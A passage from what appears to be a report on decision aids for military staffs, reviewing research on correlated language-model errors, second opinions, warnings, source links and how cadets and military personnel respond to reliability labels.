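| 13 (correlation of 0.56) | 14 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 86 (15%) |
| 15 (correlation of 0.69) | 10 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 90 (17%) |

One model alone is wrong 20% of the time. If two such models made errors independently, the answers they agreed on would be wrong only 6% of the time, which would justify skipping some checks. If they are both wrong in 15 of every 100 cases, the answers they agree on are wrong 17% of the time.

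A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. In this example the first model is right in half of the disagreements, so an officer who guesses will still make 80 correct decisions out of 100. An officer who settles 70% of the disagreements correctly will make about 86 if the models' errors are independent, but only 82 if the models share 15 errors.

### How often models make the same mistakes

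The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in 400 pairs with known preferences. As in the yes/no example, there were only two options. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At that accuracy, each model would get about eight answers in 100 wrong, and a second model would disagree on about three of those eight.

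A weaker model can have more independent errors but still be a poor second opinion. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial models and those of small open-weight ones, which were right 66% of the time. By a rough estimate, pairing a leading model with a small one would expose about four of the leading model's eight errors instead of three. But they would disagree on about 35 questions in 100, and the leading model would be right on about 30 of those. A staff that investigated every disagreement would spend most of its time confirming that the leading model was right.

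Buying the second model from another company only modestly reduces the correlation between the two models' errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models and found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including a vote or a debate, could have produced the right one for those 17. The wrong answers can still differ from each other, so a reader might at least notice that something was wrong.

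On multiple-choice questions, models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models matched more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. On 14.1% of the questions, then, an officer who saw all 15 answers would have had the right one on the screen but would not have found it by counting votes.

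Staff estimates often concern quantities or future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula converts n correlated estimates into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. A staff that asks three models to predict when the enemy will attack therefore gets little more information than if it asked one.

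Repeated answers from one model are even less independent than answers from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough estimates of quantities and found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Similar training text, the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could explain such shared errors. The exact figures may not hold for larger models, but the ranking is plausible because asking again changes the random choice of words, not the model's knowledge. A confidence score that software calculates from agreement among repeated answers has the same weakness.

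### What readers do with conflicting answers

In an experiment with 252 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three machine-written passages, each of which named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. They could not look anything up. Of the 57 people whose passages all named a country other than the one they had guessed, 54 switched, and it made almost no difference whether the passages were right.

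Seeing conflicting passages made people more cautious but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When two of three passages named one country and the third named the other, 27 of 38 people (71%) switched to the majority answer when it was correct, and 11 of 16 (69%) did when it was wrong. These groups are small, but the result resembles the general wariness that other designs produced, which helps only if the aid is wrong often enough. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, although showing a second answer should make people rely less on fluency.

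Showing more answers is not necessarily better. In simulations based on this experiment, reading two passages improved people's scores on questions about the text, while reading three lowered them. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), 19 people at a university read one GPT-4 answer to a question in some rounds and ten in others. The number of answers had no significant effect on their questionnaire ratings of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it did not count how often they accepted errors.

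The participants interpreted disagreement differently. One took the conflicting answers to mean that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another thought the variety showed how knowledgeable it was, whether or not all the facts were true. Agreement could be just as misleading. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google".

People who ask the same model again may also gain confidence without becoming more accurate. In an interview study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19. One reason they gave for this was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

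### Contradictions and sources

The main experiment in that paper gives the clearest evidence that a visible contradiction can reduce overreliance. Its 308 participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it included populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The paper reports a similar finding from a small fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, which had 16 people in each group.

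This only indirectly supports showing two drafts. The contradictions were inside single explanations, and a reader could often spot them with simple arithmetic. They also arose by chance in three of the twelve questions, so part of the difference may reflect those questions. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer that did.

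Links to sources had a more useful effect. When answers had no explanation, adding links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Because both changes are improvements, links like these would increase correct decisions however accurate the aid was. The sources in the experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, and a headquarters would have to ensure that its own were too.

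Showing a source beside an answer has an advantage over showing a second model's answer, because the reader usually knows which to believe when the source and the answer conflict. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the linked page. An officer who sees a crossing time next to the relevant line of the division order can do the same, while an officer who sees two drafts with different times still has to check them against that line. But many people won't look at the source. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly more often than those who didn't (37.0%, compared with 24.2%), but they spent about twice as long on the question.

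### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) provides the best evidence on showing a second opinion beside an AI's advice. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from a simpler AI system that classifies text. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the AI was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some participants also saw another person's judgment, which agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

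Second opinions made people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers and reject more of its right ones. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people took longer and felt more confident in their correct decisions. The effects on acceptance were greatest when the second opinion disagreed with the AI most often.

The AI's accuracy helps explain why more disagreement did not produce better decisions. With 30% agreement, the second opinion differed from the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only five, so at least nine of those disagreements were with correct advice. Lu and colleagues also conclude that disagreement with correct advice probably limited the benefit.

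A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the second opinion was labelled as coming from people or from another AI. This suggests that readers respond mainly to what the second model recommends, so a headquarters would gain little by presenting it as an independent adviser.

The third experiment had 336 participants, some of whom could request a second opinion. Those who requested at least one accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. The researchers compared them with similar people who had no such option, but people who choose to ask may differ in other ways. The option did not increase decision time, so a button that requests a second draft seems more promising than a display that always shows two. The button would still not help with errors the officer has no reason to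 suspect.

### Arguments for, against and objections

In the medical experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people who saw a diagram of the arguments for and against opened fewer links. The diagram also showed uncertainty scores, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of opposing arguments, but it suggests that seeing both sides can make people feel they have already checked.

Showing disagreeing outputs side by side can make a weak case look stronger. If five reports support a fuel estimate and one old report contradicts it, two arguments of equal length will make the question seem evenly balanced. Showing the number, date and source of the reports on each side would reduce this problem. Forcing the model to argue the weaker side could make it worse, because the model may invent a reason if the reports contain none.

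A model assigned to object has a similar problem. Its persuasiveness would be useful when the draft estimate is bad, but it can also turn people against a good one. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a chatbot's objections to expert advice changed many people's decisions.

A headquarters could test whether objections help officers tell correct drafts from incorrect ones by giving them both kinds, half with objections. If the objections lead officers to reject correct drafts as often as incorrect ones, they add only general suspicion. An objection that cites a paragraph should do better, because an officer can dismiss it in a minute if the paragraph supports the draft.

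### Courses of action and red teams

Military staffs already compare alternative courses of action and test each one against the enemy's likely reactions. For an important plan, a headquarters may also assign a red team, a group that challenges the plan's assumptions and often examines it from the enemy's point of view.

Two different courses of action may both be sound, but two conflicting estimates of the same fuel requirement can't both be right. If an interface shows both kinds of conflict the same way, officers may treat a factual error as one more option to weigh. The software should therefore send conflicting factual claims to someone who can check them before the staff compares plans.

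Courses of action can also share a false premise. If a model drafts one plan for the coast road and another for the mountain pass, and both use the same wrong fuel consumption rate, comparing the plans will not reveal the error. The staff has to check the facts behind both plans, including the facts they share.

A human red team can call the engineers, question the intelligence section about a source, or remember an exercise that no document describes. A model acting as a red team may have only the documents that the drafting model used. If the same model does both jobs, it will probably make many of the same errors in both. But a model can object to routine paragraphs that no headquarters would send to a human red team.

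### Favourites, false ranges and reading time

Readers shown several answers can pick the one that supports what they already think. One participant in the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues trusted multiple answers more because "I can always find some information that I really approve of". An officer who hopes for an early crossing may choose the draft that puts it at 0400. Having officers record their own view first would make this easier to notice but wouldn't prevent it.

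Two answers can also look like the whole range of possibilities. If one draft gives a crossing time of 0400 and the other 0500, an officer might settle on 0430, even though the order says 0630. An interface could include a "neither" option and show the relevant paragraph of the order beside it.

Reading a second 2,000-word estimate adds about eight minutes at 240 words a minute, not counting time to check facts. Showing only the differences would save most of that time, but it would hide the errors that the models share. If one model answers 40 yes/no questions in its estimate and gets eight wrong, and a second model is equally accurate with an error correlation of 0.56, the display would mark five or six answers, about three of them wrong in the first draft, and leave five errors unmarked. Labelling the unmarked answers "no difference found" would be more accurate than "confirmed", and officers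 would still need to check the important ones against the source.

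## Standing warnings and answers left unstated

A permanent notice that the model can be wrong and that someone should check its output takes almost no work to add and seconds to read, compared with minutes for a second draft. Another easy design is for the aid to give its reasoning but leave out the answer. A draft might state that a column leaves at 0230 and covers 30 kilometres at 20 km/h, so that the officer has to work out the arrival time of 0400.

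### Three designs compared

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested both designs, and a third that highlighted uncertain words, on 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two difficult five-option logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of beans in two jars (403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans). Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers at both stages. The advice on the reasoning questions was right half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

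There were four groups:

- **Plain advice:** the model recommended an answer and explained it.
- **Warning:** the same text ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the model might not know the full context.
- **Highlighting:** red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%.
- **Unstated answer:** the model argued for an option without naming it, or gave the steps of an estimate without the final calculation.

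The researchers calculated RAIR and RSR under slightly different names, and their RSR also counts cases in which the participant and the advice gave different wrong answers. They then combined the two measures:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice adopted ÷ share of wrong advice adopted

A ratio of 1 means that people switch to right and wrong advice equally often. These are the results for the reasoning questions:

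| Design | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Warning | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the warning raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). People in the highlighting and unstated-answer groups adopted significantly less of the wrong advice, but they also seem to have adopted less of the right advice.

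The evidence for the warning is fairly weak. With three designs and two tasks, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one ratio would pass the usual significance threshold even if no design worked. Neither the warning nor the other designs significantly improved accuracy. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the reasoning questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice, while accepting all the advice would have given them about 50%. Most first answers were wrong, so people who rejected wrong advice often kept their own wrong answer.

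The instruction to verify was also hard to follow, because the researchers had asked participants not to use outside resources, so they could only think again. A warning might help more in a headquarters, where an officer who heeds it could look up the answer in the order from division.

### Counting beans

For the jars, advice was good if it was closer to the true count than the participant's first guess. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, and this table counts participants as adopting the advice if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

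| Design | Better advice adopted | Other advice adopted | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Warning | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Unstated answer | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

No design significantly improved the ratio at any cut-off the researchers used. Leaving the answer unstated made people reject more bad advice, but they adopted good advice no more often than bad. Adoption of good advice fell from 80% to 45%, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for this fall. That may be a misprint, because the p-value is below 0.001 for a smaller fall, from 91% to 67%, when any movement towards the advice counts as adoption.

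The warning significantly reduced how often people copied the model's figure almost exactly when its advice was bad, from 32% to 21%. Highlighting significantly reduced such copying when the advice was good, from 47% to 30%. Bo and colleagues suggest that highlighting made people hesitate to follow advice fully, while the unfinished calculation led them to ignore it altogether.

Participants' estimates were off by 45.7% on average before the advice and 47.0% after it. If they had always chosen the better of their own guess and the model's, the error would have been 29.0%.

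### Confidence and time

On the reasoning questions, across all groups combined, people's confidence rose more after wrong choices about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones. Highlighting was the only single design for which this difference was significant. With the warning, people who switched to the model's answer gained less confidence when that answer was wrong. On the jars, only leaving the answer unstated raised confidence significantly more after right choices than after wrong ones. An officer who feels surer after reading a draft may therefore have been wrong to rely on it or wrong to reject it.

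The warning added little time, highlighting added significantly more, and leaving the answer unstated added the most. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, people given an unfinished calculation in the jar task spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice. Participants rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice. Highlighting also made the advice seem less accurate and left people less confident.

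### What the experiment leaves open

Every group answered alone first, so even the group with plain advice had a cognitive forcing function. The experiment therefore measures only what each design adds to that step. If officers did not answer first, a warning might have a larger effect because there would be more overreliance to prevent, or a smaller one because an officer who has not thought about the problem has nothing to compare with the draft.

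Each person saw only two questions per task, so people in the warning group read the warning four times in about ten minutes. The results are therefore little evidence of how it would affect an officer who sees it every day for a year. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed warning to work best for new or occasional users. They also mention an earlier classroom study in which a warning reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance.

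### Leaving the conclusion to the officer

Leaving the answer unstated is most promising when the last step is short and the officer can check its inputs. Working out an arrival time from a start time, a distance and a speed takes seconds and makes the officer look at all three. The jar results suggest that many officers will ignore the advice, even when it is right, if drawing the conclusion takes more work.

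Leaving the answer unstated also guards against only some errors. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, leaving out the conclusion would have removed the planted error, but also the contradiction that alerted some readers. If the error is in the reasoning, for example because it assumes a higher speed than the 15 km/h the column can average, the officer will calculate the same wrong time as the model, and may trust it more after doing the calculation.

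A draft without a conclusion also breaks the bottom-line-up-front rule. A headquarters could use this design only on the drafting officer's screen, so that the officer writes the conclusion before the text goes to the commander. The software would have to remove the model's answer reliably. Bo and colleagues deleted the last step of the jar estimates by hand because it was difficult to get GPT-4o to omit it through prompting alone.

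### Warnings that people already see

Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a short notice that AI can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnosis. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that students who saw the notice took the model's advice about as readily as those who did not.

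The wording may explain why this result differs from the law-school result. The commercial notice states a general fact, while the warning in the experiment by Bo and colleagues told readers to do something and came at the end of the advice. The participants and tasks also differed, so the two experiments cannot show which wording is better. A headquarters loses little by using an instruction, especially one that names the document to check.

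A longer warning can change attitudes without making people better at deciding when to use the aid. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the short notice with a set of cards about language model risks, in a study of 500 US adults that used health questions. Each card named a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the answer. People who read the cards trusted the models less (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13), and cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. Explaining how language models produce such errors had no clear additional effect.

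The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the short notice). People who knew more about AI felt more confident after reading them, while people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking felt less confident. The experiment did not measure whether anyone accepted fewer wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements.

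Professional knowledge and training do not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave some of them advice with deliberate errors. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. But the physicians were experts working in their own field and had far more preparation than an on-screen warning provides, so they are a closer match for staff officers than most participants in this research.

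Learning the right answer seems to change behaviour more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to the model's reliability when they were told the correct answers. Even then, an unhelpful model persuaded people who were unsure of their first answer 61% of the time. In final trials without feedback, models changed the minds of 89% of unsure participants and 44% of confident ones. A staff could give officers some of this feedback by showing them the errors it has found in recent drafts, although many errors are discovered too late or never.

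### Repeated warnings

A permanent notice to check an aid's output has the same weakness as a hedge on every answer. If the aid gets eight of forty statements wrong, an officer who checks them all will find nothing wrong with 32. Ignoring the notice then becomes a reasonable way to save time, and the officer may keep ignoring it when a statement is dangerous.

The best evidence that people stop noticing repeated warnings comes from computer security. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings in chatbot interfaces, cites research in which users paid less and less attention to security warnings and followed them less often. It recommends limiting redundant warnings and prioritizing serious ones. It also calls for longer trials to test whether people still notice useful warnings after the novelty wears off.

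There is much less direct evidence on AI notices. In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory survey of 52 people, Todkar (2026) claims that readers overlook a banner above AI-related text, based on a difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale. Respondents also reported that a "disclaimer" moderately influenced them on passages that had none, so the question was probably a poor measure. One respondent said that the disclaimer increased confidence in the AI by making it seem aware of its limits, a possible effect worth testing.

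A headquarters can slow habituation by showing a warning only where it applies. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed evidence of the designs they review. They consider it more promising to tell users specifically where a system fails. In a study they cite by Cabrera and others, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three subject areas. A staff's notice could read "This model sometimes gives one battalion's start time to another" and appear only beside start times. The staff would have to base the notice on errors they had found and update it when the model changed.

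### Advice that carries an organisation's name

Anything around a warning that suggests authority also works against it. *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a user study that set disclaimers about an agent's limitations against an authoritative style. Military drafts have such a style by design. An order gives times and tasks as plain statements, and a notice below it does not change how they read.

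The organisation's name may add to this effect. Blanchard and colleagues call a system an "organization-backed AI advisor" if people reasonably take it to speak for the organisation that provides it, as with an airline's chatbot or an employer's knowledge tool. GenAI.mil fits this description. Some officers may assume that somebody has checked whether its models are suitable for staff work, even if the approval covered only data security.

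The review warns that an organisation can weaken its own disclaimer by promoting the tool as reliable or already vetted. A commander who urges the staff to use a model more could have the same effect. But the review found few studies of organisation-backed advisors and says the influence of branded interfaces is understudied, so the size of any effect on officers is unknown. A headquarters could measure it by showing officers the same drafts and planted errors on the official platform and on a plain page, each with and without a disclaimer.

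Notices may also serve the organisation more than the reader, by showing that it gave a warning. Civilian courts have not always accepted this defence. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have also penalised lawyers for failing to check citations invented by AI in documents they filed. These rulings do not govern a military staff, but the practical difficulty is similar. A notice that "users should verify all output" assigns the check to everyone who opens the draft, and each of them may assume that someone else has done it. Naming one officer to compare the start times with the division order would make that assumption less likely.

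## How military users respond to labels, explanations and reliability information

Officers may react to labels and warnings differently from civilians recruited online, because they learn to follow procedures and to test equipment before they depend on it, and because some of their mistakes kill people. A few researchers have therefore tested decision aids with cadets and serving personnel, varying what these users learned about the aid or its evidence. Most of the tasks involved identifying or attacking targets, which differs considerably from drafting a staff estimate.

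### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft obscured and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

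One sentence described the source of the advice either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" to identify aircraft under these conditions or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time with either label.

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table shows how often members of each group changed their answers after the advice.

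| Description of the source | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was labelled well tested, a significant difference, while the young civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both labels. Whether the source was an algorithm or a person made no significant difference in either group. In the full sample of 9,000, however, people switched more often with the well-tested label, so this response is not limited to soldiers. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

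Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. A good test record is a sensible reason to trust an aid, but the label in this experiment had no connection with accuracy, so cadets who gave it weight were no more likely to receive correct advice. The result shows that cadets notice such a label and act on it. That helps a headquarters only if the label is true of the task at hand. A model that has passed extensive tests on extracting start times from orders could display the same label beside a forecast of enemy movement.

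### What the error rates count

The researchers then examined the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

| Outcome | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rounds with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on its advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Received right advice and did not change | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

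The groups differed significantly in how often they followed wrong advice but not in how often they failed to follow right advice. Both percentages are shares of all rounds, so 3.9% is not the share of wrong advice that was followed. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for factors such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues call the cases behind the 45% figure algorithm aversion, but they counted advice as followed only if the person changed their answer. A cadet whose first answer was already right had no reason to change it. They describe restricting the analysis to cases where the advice contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that this table includes the other cases too. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and algorithm advice in four of nine conditions, the design would produce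 about 524 rounds with algorithm advice before any restriction, close to the 516 in the table.

Any rough estimate of how often the cadets accepted helpful and harmful advice depends on how accurate their first answers were. They got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier timed rounds, and half of the advice was right, they received right advice about 258 times and already agreed with it about 199 times. The advice could have corrected a mistake in the other 59 cases, and the cadets accepted it in 29 of them. Wrong advice would have contradicted a right first answer about 199 times, and they followed it 20 times. They would therefore have accepted about 49% of the advice that could have corrected a mistake and 10% of the advice that could have caused one. If only 65% of their first answers were right, these figures become 32% and 12%. On either assumption, the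 cadets were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong, but rejected at least half of the advice that would have helped them.

The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have more reason to take advice, so the civilians' higher switching rate may partly reflect lack of skill. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

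The groups differed in more than military training. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task had not changed, but people's ideas about AI may have changed. The cadets also knew more about AI. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. Horowitz told Defense One, in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

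A little training may even do harm. Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. An officer who has attended one introductory briefing might therefore trust a "well tested" label more than one who has attended none, although neither experiment tested this directly.

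### Source data behind a strike recommendation

Besides labelling an aid in general, an interface can show the evidence behind a particular recommendation. Israeli and American researchers tested this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, using a replica of a military targeting decision support system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), but features that explained the recommendation reduced the aversion.

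In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's post, each strike scenario in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, the "explanation" was evidence that participants could weigh, which is closer to the source links that improved people's answers in civilian experiments than to a paragraph of machine-written reasoning.

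These results measure approval, and more approvals don't necessarily mean better decisions, because someone who rejects a strike that the software recommends may be making a mistake or preventing one. If people approve human and machine recommendations equally once they see the source data, they are treating the two sources alike, but they might still miss a wrong target. To test this, researchers would need to include some recommendations that the source data contradicts and others that look well supported but are wrong.

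The findings also contrast with press reports from Gaza. According to the paper, as quoted in another comment on the post, the Israeli system Lavender identified more than 37,000 people as potential targets early in the campaign, and operators reportedly approved some in as little as 20 seconds. But Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think it likely that the early accounts of operators having only seconds were incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had decided to accept.

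Even if operators did approve targets in 20 seconds, as reported, participants in an experiment could still show aversion to the software. An operator with a long list of targets may approve one quickly because a superior has set the rules and expects the list to be finished, whatever the operator thinks of the software. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, appears to describe the same project and calls its method an experimental survey. Survey participants have no list to finish and no superior waiting, and nobody dies as a result of their answers. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

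Studies of more senior officers have so far mostly measured their attitudes. Lushenko, of the US Army War College, showed senior US officers descriptions of AI systems for strategic decisions and varied the systems' features. The officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests that no single label would satisfy them, but it does not show which errors they would accept.

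### Labels on a gun camera

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested how 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy responded to labels that an aid added to video (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remotely operated weapon. In 12 video clips, a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and the trainee was to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips showed boxes around objects, with correct or incorrect labels like those from commercial recognition software.

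The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When the labels made no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, expecting people who could see less to rely more on the labels.

| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The table shows the share of correct decisions. The paper assigns these figures to one of its two sets of clips, but they match the overall averages for both. Labels had no significant effect in any of the four analyses. With blurred footage, the trainees happened to do best when the labels were wrong. The estimates are imprecise, especially for the group of 27, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

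The camera clips show how ignoring labels can lead to mistaken shots. Many trainees mistook the camera, which had an unusual shape, for a threat. In clear footage with incorrect labels, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when the stranger in military clothing held a rifle and 32% when he held the camera. The same estimates imply that correct labels would have made little difference to the 32% figure, so an aid that named the object correctly would have prevented few of these mistaken shots.

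From the questionnaire alone, the researchers might have concluded that the labels mattered a good deal. The trainees said that, with blurred footage, correct labels had helped their decision in 37.7% of cases and incorrect labels had harmed it in 45.2%. They also felt confident in most of their decisions, including wrong ones.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest two reasons for the result. People tend to trust what they see for themselves over information from an unfamiliar system. The briefing had also told the trainees that labels could be incorrect, and some may have decided to ignore them all. Every trainee heard this warning, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect. But a general warning before a task may lead people to ignore an aid entirely instead of using it selectively.

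### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

A reliability figure is more informative than a warning because it shows how often the aid fails. Researchers have studied such figures with combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid shooting their own side. In one type, a device on the rifle sends a signal and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet returns one. If no signal comes back, the aid can only mark the target as unknown, because it may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

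A soldier therefore needs to know how often an unknown target turns out to be an enemy. In laboratory simulations, researchers have told some participants how reliable the aid was and then measured their response bias, meaning how much visual evidence they needed before they fired. Suppose that every unknown target is either a friend or an enemy, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, then gives the best threshold as

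β = P(friend | unknown) ÷ P(enemy | unknown)

The soldier should fire if the target's appearance is at least β times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If 80% of unknown targets are enemies, β is 0.25. If 60% are, β rises to 0.67, so the soldier should wait for clearer evidence. Researchers can use this measure to check whether people change their behaviour by the right amount when they learn the aid's reliability, whereas a count of agreement would show only that they changed it. In real combat, shooting a friend may be much worse than holding fire, which would raise β.

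In some experiments with automated aids, reliability information helped people adjust their reliance and improved their performance, but in others it did not. One reason may be that people cannot always correct for a fault they know about. In an infantry simulation, people identified targets better with an aid than without one. But when the positions on a display of friendly forces were ten seconds out of date, the display became far less useful, whether or not people knew about the delay. Even those who knew about it could not tell where their comrades had moved in those ten seconds.

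A track record that shows 86% for every movement time doesn't help a staff officer tell which times to trust. Separate records for each type of statement help only if the officer can trust one type without trusting them all. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a "pull-down effect", in which distrust of one component spreads to the whole system. Experienced pilots could tell reliable drones in a swarm from unreliable ones, which suggests that they could resist the effect. An experienced planner might likewise distrust a model's enemy forecasts and still use the start times it extracts, while a new planner might reject both.

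### When users are already cautious

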